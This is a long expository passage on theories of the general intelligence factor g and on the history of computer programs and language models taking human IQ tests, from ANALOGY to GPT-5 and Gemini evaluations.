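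Tredoux replies that Thomson merely cut g into pieces, because if any process can contribute to any test, each one is already a small general ability. He also thinks solving a hard problem takes steps in the right order, which a larger number of independent processes would not supply. His first point describes the model fairly, but a brain researcher would still look for different things under the two theories. Thomson insisted that he meant more than that g has parts. He thought the causes behind the factors were "an inextricable tangle".

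Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two defenders of g, raised empirical objections. If a high loading means that a test uses many processes, very narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need much the same processes, yet the two tests correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, but if abilities widely shared processes, the damage should have broader effects.

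### Primary, fluid and crystallised abilities

Spearman's theory failed in its strict form. When researchers gave larger sets of tests, similar tests correlated more strongly than a single factor could explain. Heene (2008) writes in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* that Spearman himself came to accept additional group factors, such as mechanical and arithmetical ability. Heene regards this as a refutation of g, but most psychologists kept a general factor and added others beneath it.

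Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, at first described intelligence without a general factor. In 1938, after giving 56 tests to college students, he described seven primary abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He could do this because more than one set of factors usually fits the same correlations. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate 0.58, two spatial tests also correlate 0.58, and each verbal test correlates 0.40 with each spatial test. A researcher could explain these correlations with a general factor and a contrast between verbal and spatial ability, or with a verbal factor and a spatial factor.

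| | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Each spatial test | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of two products, one for each factor. For a verbal and a spatial test, the general description gives 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.40, and the other gives 0.71 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.71, which is also 0.40 after rounding. Thurstone preferred factors that made each test depend on as few of them as possible. This rule is sensible for clear description, but it cannot show which factors exist in the mind.

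Thurstone later allowed the factors to correlate. In the example, each verbal test could then depend only on the verbal factor and each spatial test only on the spatial one, if the two factors correlated at 0.69 (0.40 / 0.58). A general factor above these two is one possible explanation for that correlation. Thurstone's abilities are therefore compatible with g, but they change what a tester should report. Two people with the same total may have very different strengths, so Thurstone wanted a profile for each person.

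Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's and no relation of James McKeen Cattell, divided general intelligence into fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as matrix puzzles. Crystallised knowledge is what people have learned and can use, such as vocabulary. Cattell thought that people use fluid reasoning to build up crystallised knowledge, which would explain why the two correlate. He and his student John Horn found that they change differently with age. Fluid reasoning tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds steady or grows for decades. An adult's total score can therefore stay about the same as fluid reasoning declines and vocabulary grows.

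Horn went on to add further broad abilities but never accepted a single ability above them. Heene quotes him as writing in 2007 that "no general factor has been found". John Carroll disagreed. In a book published in 1993 he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and g at the top. Psychologists later combined his scheme with Cattell and Horn's as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which researchers have since used to define artificial general intelligence. Some of its abilities are:

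| Broad ability | Narrow ability | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction | Complete a matrix pattern |
| Crystallised knowledge | Vocabulary | Explain a word |
| Visual processing | Visualisation | Imagine folded paper opened out |
| Short-term memory | Memory span | Repeat a series of digits |
| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Cross out every A on a page |

*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), published for the centenary of Spearman's paper, reported wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with g at the top. But CHC is mainly a classification. It predicts that two vocabulary tests will correlate more strongly than a vocabulary test and a memory test, but it doesn't explain why all the tests correlate.

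### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 a group of psychologists in Amsterdam proposed that abilities correlate because they support one another while a child is growing up. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compared the mind to a lake. Suppose that clean water, plant life and fish stocks all tend to go together across lakes. Factor analysis would then find a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would not have to look for one underlying substance. The plants, the fish and the water affect each other. In the same way, a better memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, and express it as an equation for the growth of each mental process:

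rate of growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present level of the process, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps it, and the sum covers all the other processes. The first half of the formula describes growth that slows as it approaches a limit, and the second half adds the help.

Two processes are enough to show the effect. Suppose that each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up with both processes at 20. A child with limits of 13 and 10 ends up at 24 and 22, so the higher limit on one process has also raised the other. If the limits vary independently and by the same amount across a large group of children, the final levels of the two processes will correlate 0.8. Factor analysis would account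 for this correlation with a common factor, though the model does not contain one.

Researchers can check a prediction of the mutualism model by testing the same people twice. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a growing general factor or one based on Cattell's idea of investment, in which reasoning helps knowledge grow but not the reverse.

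Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulations showed that data of this kind could have favoured the other models if those had been correct. This is better evidence than more correlations from a single date. But both studies were observational, so something outside the models, such as a good school, could have contributed to both kinds of gain.

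### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea in 2016 but replaced his unspecified bonds with processes known from experiments on memory and attention. Their process overlap theory distinguishes executive processes, such as keeping attention on a goal, from processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. People use the executive processes to answer questions of all kinds, so scores on all tests correlate. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, only tests with similar content also share the specific processes, so similar tests form clusters. Thomson's random sampling does not produce these clusters, and Shalizi acknowledges that its results fit a general factor too neatly. His simulated scores easily passed a statistical test for a single factor, which scores from real intelligence tests fail.

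The theory still does not posit a general ability. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, no single process is necessary for every question on every test. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that executive processes matter so much because other strengths cannot make up for a weak executive process, whereas one verbal process can compensate for another. Suppose a verbal puzzle has an attention step and a language step, and a person gets through the first half the time and the second nine times out of ten. If the two steps are independent, the person solves 45 percent of such puzzles. Perfect language skills would raise this to only 50 percent, but perfect attention would raise it to 90 percent.

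Kovacs and Conway have simulated test results on this basis, without including a general ability, and found that a model with a general factor fits the scores. The main accounts therefore all predict the positive manifold but differ in their other predictions.

| Account | Why different tests correlate | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| g as a cause | One ability affects every test | A change in g alters scores in proportion to their loadings |
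| Thomson's sampling | Tests draw on overlapping sets of processes | Tests that use more processes have higher loadings |
| Investment of fluid ability | Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge | Reasoning predicts later gains in knowledge, more than the reverse |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other develop | Each ability predicts later gains in the others |
| Process overlap | Many questions need the same executive processes | One weak executive process lowers scores on many types of test |

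### How much g explains and predicts

Estimates of g's share of the variation in people's scores depend on the tests and the statistical method. Krakauer (2026) gives 40 to 60 percent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a study that looks for a similar factor in language models. Shalizi puts the usual figure at around a third, within a range from a quarter to two-thirds. The difference is probably due in part to the method. Krakauer's figure is for the first principal component, a weighted total chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, including some measurement error. Factor analysis tries to separate what tests share from error and from what is specific to each test.

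Different sets of tests rank people on g in almost the same order. Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues in which the general factors from separately constructed batteries correlated above 0.95. Spearman expected this because he thought the choice of tests hardly mattered as long as there were enough of them. Heene objects to a related argument, that two general factors must be the same if their patterns of loadings look alike. He imagines two sets of tests with identical loadings but uncorrelated general factors. His example is correct, but it does not undermine Johnson's result, which came from correlating the factors themselves. Thomson's theory can explain that result, because two large and varied batteries would each draw on most of the same processes.

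Krakauer also lists educational attainment, job performance and health among the things that g predicts well. An article in *The Psychologist* reports that about half the variation in tested intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7. According to the 2004 centenary article, long-term forecasts of important outcomes are more accurate when they include specific abilities as well as general intelligence.

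Shalizi thinks people exaggerate the predictive power of IQ, but he argues that even strong predictions would not show that g is a cause. A score that combined IQ, physical fitness and good looks might predict success in life better than IQ alone, since each part helps a little. Nobody would conclude that the combined score measured a single thing inside people.

### A summary or a cause

The combined score is an example of an index. Thomson once suggested that factors might have no more reality than an index of the cost of living, which goes up when bread and rent become more expensive but does not make them more expensive. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities, not the reflection of a general one. A high g may result from doing well on many tests, as a high cost-of-living index results from high prices, or it may cause a person to do well on them,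 as the temperature of the air causes a thermometer reading.

g has strong support as a summary. The positive manifold is among the best-established findings in psychology, and a single number captures a large part of it. Heene's complaint that the first principal component is a "mathematical tautology" does not affect g's use as a summary. Any table of correlations has a first component, but the mathematics does not guarantee that people who do well on vocabulary will also do well on matrix puzzles.

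Defenders of g as a cause start from the same facts and think a single cause is the simplest explanation for the positive correlations among such different tasks, the agreement between batteries and the stability of scores over a lifetime. Tredoux points out that vocabulary questions and Raven's matrices both load highly on g although they look nothing alike, and argues that any theory has to explain why. Researchers have also proposed physical candidates for g, including mental speed, working memory and brain size, and there is good evidence that these play some part in intelligence.

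Critics reply that after more than a century of research, psychologists still disagree about what g is. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, by supporters of mutualism, calls this the main criticism of the theory, though it allows that a general factor, sampling and mutualism might all play a role. Shalizi adds that the choice of tests favours g, because once psychologists accept a new test only if it correlates with the old ones, a general factor is bound to appear. He also thinks that evidence of genetic influence does not support g, because if many separate abilities are each partly heritable, their total will be heritable too.

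Whether g is a cause or a product of narrower abilities affects both the search for its biological basis and the interpretation of schooling's effects. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, argue that if mutualism is correct, searching for g in the genes or the brain is useless. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* discusses evidence that education improves particular abilities without directly raising g. If g is a cause, this means that schools do not change general intelligence. But if g is only a product of the narrower abilities, schools could have affected it only through them, and gains in one ability may later spread to the rest.

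Training experiments could help to decide, because researchers can raise one ability and see whether the others change. The results of digit-span training are discouraging for mutualism, since the benefits do not extend even to memory for letters. But the trainees were college students practising one narrow task, while van der Maas and colleagues were describing how abilities develop throughout childhood.

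## Computer programs written to pass intelligence tests

In the early 1960s researchers began to write computer programs that solved intelligence test items. Some wanted to learn how people solve such items, which correlations between test scores do not show. Others wanted to make machines more capable.

The best-known proposal for judging a machine's intelligence is older than these programs and was not based on IQ tests. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague, with an imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. This answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test, but it helps the machine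 in the game because it looks like a human mistake.

Turing's game has no norm group or fixed questions, though Turing did predict that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) regards the game as a philosophical tool for answering objections to machine intelligence, and thinks later readers mistook it for an actual test.

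Psychologists who designed machines did not always begin with tests either. Rosenblatt (1958) asked in *The Perceptron*, an early paper on artificial neural networks, how organisms detect information, store it and use it to recognise things. These questions are about what brains have in common rather than how they differ.

### ANALOGY and the geometric puzzles

Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY for his doctorate, which he completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. It solved problems of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?", mostly taken from tests for students preparing for college. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, gave several reasons for choosing these problems, including the widespread belief that they required considerable intelligence. The program could not process the drawings directly,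 so Evans described each one by hand as a list of coordinates and curves, though he thought a fairly simple program could have produced the lists from a scanner.

One of his problems contained these figures:

| Figure | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | A dot above a triangle, with a rectangle inside the triangle |
| B | The rectangle to the left of the triangle |
| C | A dot above another closed shape, with a Z inside the shape |
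| Answer 1 | The dot above the shape, with the Z inside |
| Answer 2 | The Z to the left of the shape |
| Answer 3 | The Z inside the shape |
| Answer 4 | The dot above the shape |
| Answer 5 | The Z alone |

ANALOGY first divided each figure into parts and calculated how the parts were related. To test whether the rectangle was inside the triangle, it drew a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counted how often the line crossed the triangle. An odd number, in this case one, meant that the rectangle was inside. The program also compared parts from different figures, allowing for rotations, reflections and changes of size, and so matched the rectangle and triangle in A with those in B.

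It then wrote a rule for turning A into B: remove the dot that is above the other two parts, and move the inner part to the left of the outer one without turning or resizing either.

Finally, the program tried to fit this rule to the answers. It rejected answers 1 and 5 because the step from A to B removes exactly one part, while the step from C to answer 1 removes none and the step from C to answer 5 removes two. The other three answers fitted only if the program made the rule less specific. For answer 2, it had to drop only the detail that the remaining parts were a rectangle and a triangle. For answer 3, it also had to drop the inner part's destination. For answer 4, where the inner part disappears and the dot stays, the rule kept little except that one part disappears and two remain. ANALOGY chose answer 2 because it preserved the most of the original rule. Everyone Evans had consulted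 also chose answer 2.

ANALOGY's answers sometimes differed from people's. On one problem, most people favoured answer 5 and the program chose answer 3. Evans estimated that it could solve between 15 and 20 of the 30 problems on a test of this type, and he expected it to solve about 25 with improvements he had already worked out. The median for college-preparatory students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth grade. The comparison is rough because Evans had not yet given the program a complete test for which human scores were available.

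Maksimov, who studied another type of visual puzzle, objected that Evans had mostly adjusted ANALOGY to these particular problems. Evans had supplied ready-made relations such as "left of", and the program had only a short list of answers to choose from, which removed most of the search. The part of ANALOGY that found the rules did not depend on geometry, so Evans had some reason to hope that others could reuse it. But a ninth-grader with the same score could also explain a word or find the next number in a series, which ANALOGY could not do.

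### Letter series and how people solve them

Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote a program in 1963 for a different item type, the letter series that Thurstone had used in his studies of intelligence. They wanted to explain how people solve these items. Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, describe a later version of the program, which worked in four steps. One of the series was:

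u r t u s t u t t u

1. Find letters that are the same, or that follow one another forwards or backwards in the alphabet.
2. Find how often the pattern repeats. Here it repeats every three letters, which gives urt, ust, utt and the beginning of a fourth group.
3. Write a rule for each position. The first letter is always u, the second moves one place forward in the alphabet, and the third is always t.
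4. Continue the series using the rule. The next two letters are u and t.

Kotovsky and Simon measured the length of each rule in the program's notation and found that problems with longer rules were harder for people. Among high school students, the rank correlation between rule length and errors was 0.80. Holzman and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, 0.77 to 0.79, among younger children.

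They also taught some children the program's first two steps, in about four half-hour sessions. These children made 32 percent fewer errors on a second test, while untrained children made 13 percent fewer. This suggests that people can use steps like the program's, though not that they do so without being taught. In a second experiment, fifth-graders who simply took the test four times improved about as much as the trained children had.

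Newell (1973), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, complained that psychologists were studying many small tasks without putting the results together. One remedy he proposed was a single program that could take a standard intelligence test, such as Wechsler's adult scale or the Stanford–Binet. He also described a more general idea, one program for many tasks, which should take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. ANALOGY and the letter-series program did not meet this condition, because their programmers had built the instructions in.

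### Raven's matrices

A typical item in Raven's Progressive Matrices is a grid of three rows and three columns with the last figure missing. An invented example, in words, would be:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | One circle | Two squares | Three triangles |
| Centre | One square | Two triangles | Three circles |
| Bottom | One triangle | Two circles | ? |

The number of shapes rises by one from left to right, and each row contains circles, squares and triangles, so the answer is three squares. The test-taker has to find two rules and remember the first while looking for the second. A harder item might also have a star in two of the three figures in every row. The test-taker then has to treat the absence of a star as part of the pattern.

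In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) studied why some people do better than others on the Raven Progressive Matrices. They recorded college students' eye movements and asked them to talk through their solutions. Strong and weak students alike divided a problem into small steps and found the rules one at a time. The researchers then wrote two programs that worked this way. FAIRAVEN, which performed like the median student in their sample, solved 23 of 34 problems, and BETTERAVEN, which performed like the best students, solved 32.

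BETTERAVEN differed from FAIRAVEN in two main ways. It could find more abstract rules, including those in which something is absent from one of the figures. It also had a component that kept track of its goals, recording which rules it had found and what remained to be done, and returned to an earlier step when an attempt failed. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people differ on Raven's test mainly in these two abilities.

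The two programs show that such differences can produce the gap in scores, but not that they do so in people. Other evidence came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves discs between pegs and must keep track of many intermediate goals. Errors on it correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's test, although the two look nothing alike. Kovacs and Conway's executive processes are a later version of much the same idea. However, the researchers had described the figures to the programs in symbols, so the programs could not reveal differences in how well people see the patterns.

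### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi, a third-year undergraduate at Monash University in Australia, and her teacher David Dowe presented a much less ambitious program in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. They had noticed that the same few question types appear again and again. Their program looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type, and then ran a procedure written for it.

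For number series, the program tried the patterns that test writers use most, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed number. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. In one puzzle, the solver must find two letters that complete a word beginning "wi" and start another ending in "nt". The letters "se" work, giving "wise" and "sent", but so do "re" and "de". A person had to retype this puzzle as "2-wi-nt" before the program could work on it.

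The program handled only these two types of question. It had no procedure for matrices, pictures, codes or odd-one-out questions, and on those it was given the score that guessing would earn on average, such as a fifth of a point for a question with five options.

| Test | Program's IQ |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. online test | 108 |
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| Online test from Norway | 60 |
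| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 |

Most of these tests came from a popular book or from websites, so their average is weaker evidence than a score on a professional test such as Wechsler's. Sanghi and Dowe wrote that a score above 120 on one test and below 50 on another would be rather abnormal. The program's scores did not differ by that much, but its highest and lowest were still 53.5 points apart, or more than three and a half standard deviations. It did well on tests with many number problems and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

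Sanghi and Dowe suggested that some people might call the program intelligent. Others might conclude that IQ tests are easy to automate because the examiner needs little intelligence, only a list of questions with known answers. The judge in Turing's imitation game can ask about an earlier reply and change direction, which makes the game much harder to prepare for.

### Psychometric AI and the challenge to Watson

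Since 2003 Selmer Bringsjord, an American philosopher and computer scientist, has argued for an approach he calls psychometric AI. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) explains that because intelligence is hard to define, the approach relies on the psychologists who measure it. On this view, a machine is intelligent if, and only if, it does very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have validated, and artificial intelligence is the field that tries to build such machines. Bringsjord later added tests of creativity, mechanical ability and other mental abilities.

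Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein had earlier objected that someone would have to prepare a machine specially for every task on an IQ test. Bringsjord replied that this was true of narrow tests made up of geometric analogies but not of broad ones such as Wechsler's, in which the examiner also asks about everyday matters, such as why tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. This reply is only partly convincing, because programmers can still prepare for the parts of a broad test one by one, even though this takes more work than preparing for a narrow test. Bringsjord's own laboratory built a robot that solved Wechsler's block puzzles, then began separate work on the subtest in which people arrange pictures into a story.

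In February 2011 IBM's program Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, who had surveyed experts' definitions of intelligence with Sternberg in 1986, responded with *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011). He offered to have intelligence researchers construct a unique set of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ. At the first level, programmers could supply data and then add methods for organising it. At the second, they would have to supply all the methods before the data, and the computer would have to organise the data itself, as people do. Detterman doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

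Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi's program had already done much of what Detterman asked. It had taken a quarter of a semester to write and could pass tests that were new to it. They agreed that IQ tests were better measures than chess or quiz shows, but thought testers could not simply transfer them to machines.

Their first objection was that Detterman's colleagues could easily choose questions that the average person could answer and the program could not. Websites do this when they ask visitors to read distorted letters to prove that they are human, but nobody thinks that this task measures intelligence. A test made up of whatever machines currently fail would measure the gap between people and current machines, and testers would have to replace it as the machines improved.

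Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also pointed out that machines have no norm group. An item counts as difficult because few people solve it, and has a high loading on g because people who solve it tend to do well on other items. Both measures depend on the people in the sample. A programmer can write a program that fails items people find easy and solves items they find hard. Series completion has a high loading in people but is simple to program, while reading distorted letters probably has a low loading but was hard for machines at the time.

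An alternative was to calculate difficulty mathematically. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo had helped to devise the C-test, which measures the difficulty of a letter series by the length of the shortest program that can generate it. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their IQs. But Sanghi's program could do slightly better than people on the C-test too, so defining difficulty precisely did not prevent a simple program from scoring well. Legg and Hutter, and later Chollet, proposed other tests and definitions with machines in mind.

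### When a correct answer is evidence of general ability

The objection common to these disputes has five premises:

1. A test contains a few items, and the tester wants to know how the test-taker would do on many other tasks.
2. A correct answer supports that inference only if whatever produced it would also help with the other tasks.
3. A special-purpose procedure can produce correct answers to one type of item without helping with anything else.
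4. Most people who take a test unprepared have no such procedure for its items.
5. A programmer who knows the type of item can write one, and this is often the easiest way to get a high score.

It follows that the same correct answer can be good evidence of general ability in a person and almost none in a program.

Suppose, for example, that someone with high general ability has a 90 percent chance of completing a number series, and someone without it has a 10 percent chance. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the person has high ability by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so even odds become 9 to 1. A program written to complete number series might have a 90 percent chance of success whether or not it has any general ability. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the program has general ability by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, leaving them unchanged. Gignac and Szodorai call such a score artificial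 achievement.

The fourth premise is not always true, because coaching can raise a person's score on one type of item, as it did for the two students who learned to repeat 68 and 82 digits. But testers can usually ask people whether they have practised, and few people spend hundreds of hours on a single subtest.

Thomson's theory that intelligence consists of many small processes raises a more difficult objection. If he was right, people also solve problems with many limited procedures and may have no general ability either. But each of Thomson's processes contributes to many different tests, whereas the procedure for number series in Sanghi's program contributes nothing to its word puzzles.

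*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, reviewed about thirty programs that took such tests, half of them published since 2011. Very few handled more than one type of test, and many had much of the solution built in. Testing programs on more types of problem would not fully solve this, because a programmer can write a "big switch" that sends each problem to its own specialised procedure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended software that generates new problems, and new types of problem, so that programmers cannot prepare for all of them. The criticism about built-in solutions does not count against FAIRAVEN or the letter-series program, because their creators used them to study how people solve the items and did not offer their scores as proof of intelligence.

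A few systems already depended less on prepared solutions. Peter Turney's PairClass learned to recognise analogies from large amounts of text, without anyone coding the relations by hand. Turney gave it seven tests designed for people, and on a multiple-choice synonym test for learners of English it scored higher than the average human test-taker. Language models have since solved matrix problems without hand-written rules. For systems that learn, the fifth premise depends on whether the training data contained the test items or others very like them, rather than on what a programmer wrote.

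## Language models given human IQ tests

A language model learns to solve number series and analogies through training, whereas Sanghi and Dowe wrote procedures for such questions into their program. A high score from a language model is therefore harder to dismiss than one from a special-purpose program, but it is also harder to interpret, because the training text may contain the test.

### Matrix problems written as digits

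Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI, with 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 could not process images, so they rewrote Raven's type of puzzle in digits. An invented example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 1 | 5 2 | 5 3 |
| Centre | 8 4 | 8 5 | 8 6 |
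| Bottom | 2 7 | 2 8 | ? |

The first digit stays the same across each row and the second rises by one, so the answer is 2 9. Webb and colleagues generated new problems, so neither the model nor the students could have seen them. GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. It also tended to have trouble with the same kinds of problems as the students, such as those that combined several different rules. GPT-4, its successor, did better still in early tests.

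Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without direct training for it. They also pointed out that problems made of digits require less work than ordinary Raven's problems, in which the test-taker has to pick out the objects and separate their shape from their size. Evans's and Carpenter's programs didn't have to do this work either, because they were given descriptions of the figures. The difference seems to matter little for people, whose error rates on the digit problems were close to those on Raven's originals.

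### Moving the gap

Webb and colleagues had also used letter strings. Told that a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its training data, so they gave it a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n, because n follows t in this alphabet.

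Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three GPT models and several hundred people on such variants. On the simplest letter problems, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people got 75 percent right and GPT-4 got 45 percent. The models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked directly, so they could follow the new letter order. Both people and models did badly on the hardest problems.

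Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices, either by moving the gap to a random cell or by replacing the digits with other symbols. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Gap in the last cell | Gap in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

Someone who has found the rules of a matrix can fill any cell. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions, so it had not misread the puzzle. It probably did not succeed by simply recalling familiar digits, since replacing them with symbols made hardly any difference. A more likely explanation is that language models learn by continuing texts, and a matrix with its last cell missing is a text that breaks off.

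Lewis and Mitchell's experiment also had limits, because they told the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, and did not test models trained to work through a problem first. A failure under one set of instructions is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models can also solve the altered-alphabet problems.

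Newer models do well on written matrices. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used matrices of character strings, with rules about features such as length or the number of vowels. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, answered 61 percent correctly, while nine people averaged 44 percent. But the missing entry was always in the last cell, so the result does not address Lewis and Mitchell's objection.

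### The Wechsler scale

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models most of the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult scale. They turned each item into a written or illustrated prompt, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers. The verbal subtests covered vocabulary, general knowledge and the likenesses between words. The memory subtests included digit span and mental arithmetic. Models that accepted images also took picture subtests, among them matrices and drawings with a part missing. Each group of subtests gives an index on the IQ scale:

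| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | no images |

GPT-4o's verbal index was 83 points above its perceptual index, a gap that only about 0.2 percent of the norm group show. The perceptual weakness was already shrinking on some tasks. Claude 3 Opus had scored at the bottom of the range when choosing shapes to balance a pair of scales, but its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the human average. Neither model could find the missing parts of pictures.

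Some of the same researchers then wrote a harder set of tests modelled on Wechsler's. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave it to several generations of Google's Gemini models. Three of them had these percentages correct:

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 97 | 98 | 99 |
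| Matching long strings of digits | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Balancing scales, in words | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Balancing scales, in pictures | 28 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing patterns | 36 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues infer that the models' design favours language and that larger models and more data may not be enough to correct this. Their newest results don't fit that conclusion well. The two versions of the scales problem use the same mathematics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both. It also scored 80 percent on missing parts, well above every earlier Gemini model except 3.0 Flash, which scored 69. Performance is still weaker on pictures than on language, and OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4 show a similar gap. But no human norm group has taken these tests, so the percentages don't show whether a model is now above or below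 the average person.

### Published IQs and basic tasks

The website TrackingAI regularly gives new models two sets of puzzles and publishes the results as IQs. One set is Mensa Norway's online test, which is publicly available, and the other is private. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, a conference paper from October 2025, Jaš and Gams traced the best score on each. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the best score rose from about 80 to 140 on the Mensa test and from about 70 to 125 on the private one. Among people, 125 is near the 95th percentile.

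Jaš and Gams projected that these trends would reach about 170 and 145 by September 2026. The score of 170 may not be possible, since they give the range of the Mensa results as 85 to 145. The measured scores come from models that developers have since replaced.

Haznitrama and colleagues took a different approach with NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from clinical psychology, which they gave to ten models, mostly from 2025. Besides matrices, it includes a search task and a card-sorting task. In the search task, the test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find a token. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, so a careful player avoids boxes already used and boxes just found empty. The score combines success with care:

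score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes 20 avoidable errors in 100 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The harder version has 12 boxes and two tokens.

| | Matrices, as images | Boxes, as text | Boxes, as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.22 | 0.87 | below 0.01 |
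| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| People | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The columns for boxes show the harder version. The human figure for matrix images comes from an earlier study, and the other two human figures come from 11 young adults. The best models matched or beat people when the task was in words but fell behind when it was in pictures. People did about equally well with the boxes in either form. Models came closest to people in card sorting, where the player must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it.

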